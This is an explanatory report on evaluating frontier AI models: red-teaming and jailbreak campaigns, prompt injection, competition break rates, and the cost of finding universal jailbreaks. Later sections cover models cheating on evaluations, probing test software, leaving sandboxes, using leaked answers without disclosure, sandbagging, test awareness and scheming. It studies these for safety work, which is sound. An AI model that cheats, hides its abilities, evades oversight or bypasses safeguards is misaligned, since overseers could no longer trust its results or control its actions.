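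Even the three factors can hide a great deal once someone has multiplied them. Here are two invented models with the same overall score:

| | Motive | Capability | Evasion | Score | Score if a user supplies the motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Model B is less likely than Model A to pursue harmful goals of its own. But when a malicious user sets the goal, which effectively raises motive to 1, Model B scores twice as high as Model A. Training that reduces harmful motives would lower both models' overall scores but would do little to reduce the risk from malicious users.

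## Red-teaming: testing the model and its safeguards with attackers

The help a malicious user could get from a model depends partly on how hard they try. Red-teaming reflects this better than a benchmark because attackers adapt to the model's responses and keep trying until they find a failure or run out of time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports fixed and adaptive tests of the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The fixed test scored the share of prompts that Astra refused. In the adaptive test, automated attackers read each answer and adjusted their strategy, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A model that resists 99 out of 100 attacks would score 99% on a fixed test but fail an adaptive one.

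A fixed set of attacks can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI builds its fixed sets from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so older models will do badly on them. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training.

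One successful attack proves that the safeguards can fail, but if attackers find none, that shows only that those attackers failed with the methods and time they had.

### Probing for capabilities and attacking safeguards

Experts sometimes red-team a model to find out what it can do. They work with as few safeguards as possible and look for abilities that nobody has written a test for. Developers' formal assessments typically cover weapons, cyber-attacks and AI research, according to the Frontier Model Forum, so they could miss a dangerous ability in another area. If an expert finds one, evaluators still have to build a proper test to learn how reliably the model can use it.

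Attackers who test safeguards already know roughly what the model can do, and they want to get it past its protections.

A campaign can produce evidence of both kinds. In July 2025, the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two software flaws that at first looked useless because other protections blocked them. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

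A tester who rated the two flaws separately would have called both harmless. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find them, so the test of the agent's security also gave some evidence of its hacking ability.

### How a campaign runs

The organisers first recruit people whose expertise matches the threat. AISI's team for biological misuse combined experience of attacking AI systems with knowledge of biosecurity. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) reports that Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance draws more widely on universities, independent researchers and regional experts. Regional experts may notice failures that a team working only in English would miss.

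The developer then decides how much access to give. When AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, OpenAI supplied unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and OpenAI switched off its account bans. These advantages, which no outside attacker would have, helped AISI find more flaws, but they also make its success a poor guide to how quickly a member of the public could do the same.

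Before testing starts, everyone should agree on what counts as a violation. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, stress this for hacking, because the same program can protect a network or break into one. They recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's answer, and counting the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. Cyber experts should then judge whether what the model built is dangerous. Expert judgment matters in biology too, where AISI warns that its measure of whether a model complies doesn't show whether the answer is correct or whether a novice could use it.

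Judges also have to rule out attacks that succeed only by luck. In one of its public competitions, the security company Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it worked in several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed.

Red-teaming campaigns last from hours to months. AISI and OpenAI worked together from May until the release of GPT-5 in August, meeting about once a week. AISI attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. Other campaigns on the same biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours.

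AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to fix the product or change how it enforced its rules, and others led it to retrain the classifiers that screen conversations. A public account of red-teaming has to leave out the working attacks, but it can include the hours spent, the attackers' access, the definition of success and whether anyone retested the fixes. Without those details, readers can learn very little from a statement that no serious problems were found.

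### Experts, competitions and automated attackers

Experts are best at understanding a complicated system and devising a new attack on it, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. But experts are scarce, and a small team may keep using the methods it already knows.

Public competitions bring in far more people. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes them as a unique way to see how systems hold up under adversarial pressure. Gray Swan ran its first competition in autumn 2024, with 631 participants and 100,000 attempts. In spring 2025 it ran a month-long contest with AISI, where participants tried 1.8 million times to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. Gray Swan (2025) reported that about 62,000 of these attempts succeeded. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company relaunched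 its competition site in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes.

Competition rules affect how results should be interpreted. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a regular practice event, hides the models' names and forbids participants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after it ends. Hiding the names stops participants from looking up a model's known weaknesses. The ban on sharing keeps the contest fair, but real attackers can pool their discoveries, so the results may understate what attackers could do together.

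Automated attackers can keep prompting a model after a person would get bored. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team asking a system how to make a lethal mixture. When the system refused, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually complied.

Developers also use automated attackers in training. OpenAI built one called GPT-Red to harden its models against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page, email or other material redirect an agent. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI considered GPT-Red too effective to release.

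In OpenAI's own prompt injection tests, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so attacks succeeded about one eighteenth as often. But OpenAI also used the same approach to train Astra, and a model can learn to resist one particular attacker. An outside test showed a smaller improvement. Using 1,810 attacks collected in Gray Swan's competitions, it estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests measure success differently, so the gap between their results is only suggestive.

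### Gray Swan's November 2026 competition

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from the company's benchmarks and competitions. The newest competition ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and ranked 24 models. Attackers broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra least often, in 0.3% of attempts, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL most often, in 11.4%.

Besides the ranking, the tracker shows that 4,508 red-teamers made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. These totals almost certainly cover November alone, because Gray Swan has tested 147 models in its 19 competitions since 2024. A separate figure of 8.5 million covers all the company's red-teaming, but it counts conversations rather than attempts, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

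In the November totals, an attempt is a single message from a user. If someone breaks a model with the tenth message of a conversation, that counts as ten attempts and one break. The break rate is then 10% per message, even though the attacker succeeded in the only conversation. Attackers who build up slowly can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

The number of breaks is probably higher than the number of distinct weaknesses. Only 1,179 participants broke anything, averaging 133 breaks each, and many of those breaks were probably the same method used on another model or request.

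The tracker also has benchmarks for specific dangers, which give the chance that a single attempt to get help with a chemical or biological weapon succeeds:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates shouldn't be compared with the competition's. Gray Swan draws on its competitions for the attacks in its tests, so a benchmark may contain methods that have already worked elsewhere, while the competition total includes beginners' first attempts.

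### Why low break rates can add up

If attempts are independent, the formula for pass@k gives the chance of at least one break:

| Attempts | 0.3% per attempt | 2.8% per attempt | 11.4% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 25% | 70% |
| 100 | 26% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 78% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On this calculation, even the hardest model in the competition would probably give way to someone willing to send 500 messages.

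The competition's totals show that attempts aren't independent. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent that many would almost certainly succeed, yet 74% of participants never did. Many of them probably gave up after a few messages, and the rest differed greatly in skill.

Suppose one attacker in 100 knows a method that works 30% of the time, and everyone else's methods never work. The average success rate is still 0.3% per attempt, but an attacker picked at random has a 1% chance of succeeding within 500 attempts, compared with 78% in the table. But if that one attacker publishes the method, anyone who copies it has a 97% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

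This kind of reuse is common. The Decoder reported that in the 2025 competition, attacks that worked on the most secure models often worked on other companies' models too, and people could reuse them with very few changes. A low break rate is therefore fairly reassuring about casual users who invent their own attacks. For everyone else, the difficulty of finding the first attack that works in general matters more.

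### What a general break costs

AISI measures the strength of a system's safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025, AISI had found one for every system it had tested. With these attacks, the systems' answers to forbidden questions were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

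The effort needed to get past safeguards had risen sharply for some systems. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The 40-fold increase comes from two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, so it isn't a general trend. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI took about 5 hours to break safeguards against biological misuse, but 10 minutes to break those against other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation, and AISI attributes most of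 the rest to how much work companies put into their defences.

In May 2026, The Star reported that AISI's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The earlier seven-hour result concerned a different harm, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had weakened. If anything, the hacking result suggests that strong protection had begun to spread beyond biology, although one system is weak evidence for that.

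The research nonprofit FAR.AI puts a price on the same effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an automated toolkit that recombined known methods into several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, then estimated what finding one would cost:

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
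|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The prices are for a low-effort attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit. For some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal attacks about tenfold. A $14,000 cost would put off a curious teenager, but a criminal group could easily pay it.

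Attackers can also choose which model to use. Oathout and colleagues tried 1,849 cyber misuse prompts and found that the leading model with public weights produced a violation 44% of the time, while the two best closed models stayed below 1%. Strong safeguards on one model therefore do little to stop an attack that a less protected model could help with just as well. They matter most for capabilities that only the protected model has.

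Measuring an attack's difficulty in hours and dollars also leaves out the risk of getting caught. By the end of the 2025 campaign, AISI's team set off many warnings while developing universal attacks on OpenAI's full system. With account bans on, OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker doing the same and removed the account. Someone who starts with a finished attack needs far fewer attempts, so the company has less chance to notice.

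## How test results mislead, and how evaluators notice

Evaluators have to check whether a test result is accurate before anyone acts on it. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and several other problems can distort the result in either direction.

| Problem | Effect on the result | Common sign |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The model looks more capable if nobody notices, and perhaps less capable if every cheating run counts as a failure | Actions outside the task's rules |
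| Leaked questions | The model looks more capable | Higher scores on published questions than on private ones |
| Saturation | Strong models look alike | Scores bunched near the maximum |
| Test awareness | The model behaves better or worse than in real use | Behaviour changes when the prompt mentions a test |
| Sandbagging | The model looks less capable | The score jumps after a little training on the task |

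### Cheating

An agent may reach its goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid. In a hacking test, for example, it might attack the software that runs the test instead of attacking the target. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating had attempted it.

AISI used a language model to read each run's reasoning and actions and flag any step outside the task's limits. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs of each model:

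| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, each rate has a margin of error of 2 to 3 percentage points. The gap between the top and bottom rows is therefore probably real, but the order of neighbouring rows could be due to chance. AISI treats the rates as minimums because its monitor may miss some attempts. It found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks a developer's training methods matter a good deal.

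Common tactics included searching the internet for solutions and probing the test software for the answer. AISI had misconfigured one task so that it was unsolvable, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Anthropic similarly found that Claude Mythos 5.1 tried to leave its sandbox when a task was impossible from inside. A broken task can therefore make a model look both less capable and more prone to cheating.

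Evaluators can't reliably detect cheating by asking the model afterwards. The models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong in less than half of cases and often said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI has people review transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes. To its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but reviewers can check only for the kinds of cheating they recognise.

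### Whether a forbidden shortcut counts

After finding a cheating run, the evaluator has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

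| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting them as successes credits the model with long software projects it never did. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

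The best choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Breaking into the test software can take real hacking skill, so it may be evidence about hacking even when it doesn't measure software engineering skill, especially since a criminal wouldn't follow the test's rules either. But if the flaw exists only in the test, exploiting it shows little about attacks on real companies. The evaluator learns most by closing the loophole and running the task again. Until then, publishing all three figures shows readers how much the result depends on the choice.

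METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement, because a trend can't show whether a particular model has departed from it.

### Leaked questions

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers have reached the model. This can happen in training, when the model learns from a web page that contains them, or during the test itself. BrowseComp, for example, tests whether a model can find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the test's answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a model can come across them while searching. It also reports a more unusual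 problem. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Even a partial leak can raise a score noticeably. Suppose a model could answer 40% of a test's questions without having seen them before, but 20% of the test's questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score will be 52% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4).

Models don't reliably disclose using a leaked answer. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 coding tasks in which the solution was already in the files, for example in a newer version of the same software. The model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The sample was small, and three other Claude models had higher rates.

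Evaluators can keep some questions private and compare scores on those with scores on the public ones. They can also block websites known to contain the answers, and Anthropic publishes the blocklist it uses for Humanity's Last Exam. Evaluators can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find test material and remove it from training data, although this doesn't help if someone copies a question without the string.

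Whether looking up an answer invalidates a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure whether an agent can discover new security flaws, a published account of the flaw ruins the task. But if the threat is a criminal attacking out-of-date software, looking up a known attack is a realistic part of the task, because the criminal would do the same.

### Saturation

A test saturates when the best models pass nearly all of it, as happened with the longest cyber tasks in AISI's short suite. Two models with very different abilities may then get the same score, and a chart of the scores would level off even if the models were still improving quickly.

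Errors in the answer key can make a test saturate below 100%. If 3% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97%. A model that scores 99% has probably been exposed to the answer key.

Saturation is a problem when a developer has tied a decision to the test. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the model scored within the range the company associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That is reasonable, but an inconclusive result gives no reassurance, and the developer still needs a harder test to find out whether the model is dangerous.

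### Test awareness

A model has test awareness when it recognises that it is probably being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites an early systematic study by Needham and colleagues (2025) of how models distinguish tests from real use. It also mentions that, before this study, Claude 3 Opus remarked unprompted in 2024 that a task looked like a test, and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could later recognise tests of its alignment and often identify their precise purpose.

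Larger models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability rose consistently with model size in several families of open-weight models. A model may also make this distinction without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real ones. For every model, the classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores are imperfect, but they show that the models' internal activity contains some information about whether a prompt is a test.

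The system cards that developers publish with new models now report test awareness routinely. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examine transcripts of its behavioural tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the share in which a belief that it was being tested appeared to shape a real choice by the model:

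| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is a good one. A model that called off an attack because it suspected a test would count the same as a model that went ahead because the target seemed fake.

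When a model knows it is being tested, propensity results become less reliable than capability results. Noticing that a network is simulated doesn't give a model the ability to break into it, so a success is still good evidence of capability, and only a failure becomes doubtful, because the model might have held back. A propensity test measures what the model chooses to do, and the model might choose differently in real use, whether it behaved well or badly in the test.

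Test awareness can make models look safer, but it doesn't always. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's test awareness and decreased when they added it. But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. The tests covered how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles.

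Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct descriptions shifted them in the opposite direction from wrong ones. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated wrong guesses about a test's purpose. For instance, a model that mistakes a warning for a test of its persistence might continue when it should stop.

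A small experiment on Anthropic's models may fit this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 could have cheated less because it was told the task was a test or because it was given a hint about the test's purpose. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single task of this kind and calls it tentative.

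Developers can't safely dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought the situation was fake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's July 2026 incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

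XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects better training or awareness of the test. Evaluators can get some evidence by running the same scenario with and without signs of a test and reporting the difference. They can also compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness of tests. If so, evaluators will increasingly need access to the models' internals.

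### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models could adjust their performance to resemble a weaker system's. Models can also underperform by accident. A developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, and a model trained not to refuse may give poor answers instead.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that AISI ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic to test whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three performed normally. A second team, which didn't know which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to identify them by reading transcripts,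 changing prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagged all three that were not. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Random guessing would get two or three right on average.

The training worked much better than those results suggest. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. Some of the models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so the team still couldn't tell from improvement alone which models had been sandbagging.

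For a dangerous capability evaluation, recovering a hidden ability matters more than identifying which model hid it. If a model that wasn't hiding anything improves after training on one example, the evaluator has a better estimate of what it can do. Such false alarms matter more to someone trying to decide whether a model is deceptive. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

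The result may not carry over to a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance tied to a password may be easier to undo, and they used only tests with clear right answers. The training examples also have to match the tasks in the test, since training on other tasks didn't work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* adds that nobody can supply a correct example of something people don't know how to do, such as finding a new type of security flaw.

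There is little evidence of sandbagging in released models. Anthropic found no instances when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but the model was also among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

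### What a failed test can show

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* includes sandbagging in a broader argument. It accepts that a model's success on a test sets a lower limit on its ability, but argues that tests cannot set an upper limit, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do.

In the paper's best example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory flaw) in one benchmark. When other researchers built a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when given several attempts. A model may also learn a missing skill from material it reads during a task, so narrowly failing every part of an attack doesn't prove that the model is safe.

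However, a failed test can be strong evidence without being proof. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the model then fails the test. How much that should reassure the evaluator depends on how often the test would reveal the ability if the model had it:

| Chance that the test would reveal the ability | Chance that the model has it anyway, after failing |
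|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 95% | 2% |

Strong elicitation raises the figure in the left column, and evaluators can raise it further by testing something easier than the feared harm. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can understand its own situation and get around oversight. A model would need both abilities to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue goals its developer didn't intend. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully, and makes that case for Gemini models.

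Developers can also leave a safety margin by acting well before a score reaches the level they consider dangerous. The margin has to be large enough to cover whatever the evaluators missed. GPT-4 Turbo's later score was fourteen times its first, so a margin that allowed for a threefold improvement would have been too small.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can know what belongs in the left column. For misuse, evaluators can make a reasonable estimate, because they only need to draw out a model's abilities better than likely attackers can. The paper concedes that this is possible in principle, especially if evaluators can train the model and attackers can't, but it considers current tests inadequate. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model or its developer publishes the weights.

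The estimate is much less reliable for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found and that it might have hidden on purpose. The DeepMind approach helps only if the model isn't deliberately underperforming on those tests too. A negative result can therefore support the claim that ordinary criminals won't get much help from a model, but it is weaker evidence that the model couldn't escape human control.

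### Checks for someone else's evaluation

- Check how long the evaluators had and how much computing power they could use. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the pace of development and rising computing costs were squeezing testers.
- Find out who could change the report. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the post as formal oversight.
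- See whether people read the transcripts, and how they scored runs in which the model cheated.
- Look for separate scores on private questions, and ask whether the model could search the web during the test.
- If scores are close to the maximum, don't assume that two models are equally capable.
- Look for the score that would have counted as dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but complained that it was unclear what result would have.
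- If the model behaved well, check whether anyone measured how its behaviour changed when it suspected a test.
- If the model failed, check whether the evaluators trained it on examples of the task, and whether its score was still rising when they stopped.

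## Which combinations raise the greatest concern

Evaluators who trust their results still have to decide which dangers deserve the most attention. Four criteria help:

- **Severity:** how much harm a success could do, and whether anyone could contain it afterwards.
- **Number of people:** how many people could cause the harm if they wanted to.
- **Abilities present:** how many of the required abilities current models have shown, preferably together in one task.
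- **Remaining obstacles:** what would still stop an attempt, such as scarce materials or alert defenders.

The number of people capable of a terrible attack matters because very few of them ever try. Suppose one capable person in 100,000 attempts an attack each year. With 1,000 capable people, there would be about one attempt a century. With a million, there would be about ten a year, even if each attempt were no more dangerous than before.

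### The 2023 list and the 2026 report

More than 50 experts contributed to the UK government's 2023 paper on frontier AI. They highlighted five capabilities that could make an AI system more likely to threaten humanity's existence:

- autonomy
- evading shutdown or human oversight, including by copying itself or moving its code elsewhere
- cooperating with other highly capable AI systems
- situational awareness, for instance if a model acts differently in training than after release, so that testers miss harmful characteristics
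- self-improvement

All five items on the list describe a system acting on its own. The list does not include hacking or biology, although the paper elsewhere names giving new capabilities to a malicious actor as a likely type of risk.

Bengio and colleagues organise the 2026 International AI Safety Report by type of harm instead, with influence, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Their report also has more evidence to draw on. It records that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which is what the 2023 experts feared about situational awareness. It is more tentative about self-improvement, and treats AI speeding up AI research as one way that progress could accelerate dramatically by 2030.

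An evaluator needs both lists. Hacking, which is on one list, becomes much more dangerous when a model also has autonomy, which is on the other. But a model could guide a novice through weapons work without having any of the five characteristics from 2023, and an evaluator who tested only for those would miss that danger.

### Hacking skill, planning and autonomy

A model that can only find software flaws needs an expert to choose the targets, connect the steps of an attack and recover when something fails. Planning lets the model connect the steps itself, and autonomy lets it do so without supervision. Together, the three capabilities allow one person with little skill to run many attacks at once.

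The evidence is strongest for this combination of the five, because both Astra models used the abilities together to take over Zero Energy. The newer model did so at a median cost of $168. If an agent succeeded only once in 50 attempts against real networks, and failures cost as much as successes, each break-in would cost about $8,400, which many criminal groups could afford.

Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools to help with real operations. This is a weaker claim than saying that AI runs whole attacks, and the companies see only what happens on their own services.

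AISI hasn't yet shown that the models can get past alert defenders or reliably break in from outside. A criminal would also have to get around the safeguards, steal a model or settle for a less protected one.

Most computer break-ins cost money or expose private data, and victims can usually restore their systems. Killing large numbers of people would probably require disabling something like a power grid and keeping it disabled. Many simultaneous attacks are the greater worry, especially if they exploit one flaw in software that thousands of organisations use.

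### Biological knowledge, accuracy and patient guidance

Knowledge and accuracy raise more concern together than separately, because novices usually can't spot a wrong instruction. At Claude Fable 5.2's error rate on AA-Omniscience, someone who needed 40 facts of similar difficulty would receive about five false ones, any of which might ruin the work.

Patient guidance could correct some of those errors. A model can do some of a supervisor's work if it retains a record of what the novice did last week, can interpret a photograph of the failed result, and responds with a question about the most likely mistake. It can also answer the same basic question repeatedly. A textbook may be more accurate, but it can't provide this kind of interactive guidance.

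So far, researchers have shown individual capabilities more clearly than their combined effect. Models do well on written questions and plans, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no significant benefit on its main outcome. A similar trial with current models would provide the most useful missing evidence.

The trial also tested only novices, which leaves out people with some training, such as biology graduates. A biology graduate already has some of the manual skill that a model can't provide, and so might gain much more from a model's knowledge than a novice would. There are far fewer biology graduates than novices, but still a great many.

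Even a capable person would have to obtain materials without attracting attention and carry out every stage in order. These obstacles matter a great deal because an infectious disease can spread far beyond where someone releases it, and the deaths it causes are irreversible.

### Research skill and autonomy

A model that can both propose good experiments and run them without a person can do part of the work of building its successor, which may then do a larger part. A model that needs a person to run each experiment can work only as fast as that person, and an autonomous model with poor judgement wastes expensive computing power. Building a better model does not directly cause harm, but the new model may also be better at hacking and biology.

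METR examined how far this has gone at Anthropic in an assessment published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

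| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on its combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

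The evidence for a lasting change also depends on models that the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models alone would fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no other change in the rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Adding Anthropic's internal models makes a faster rate more plausible.

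METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but with substantial uncertainty.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. The disagreement is about a different use of computing power. Companies need chips to train the final model, but they also need them to test ideas along the way. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

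software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

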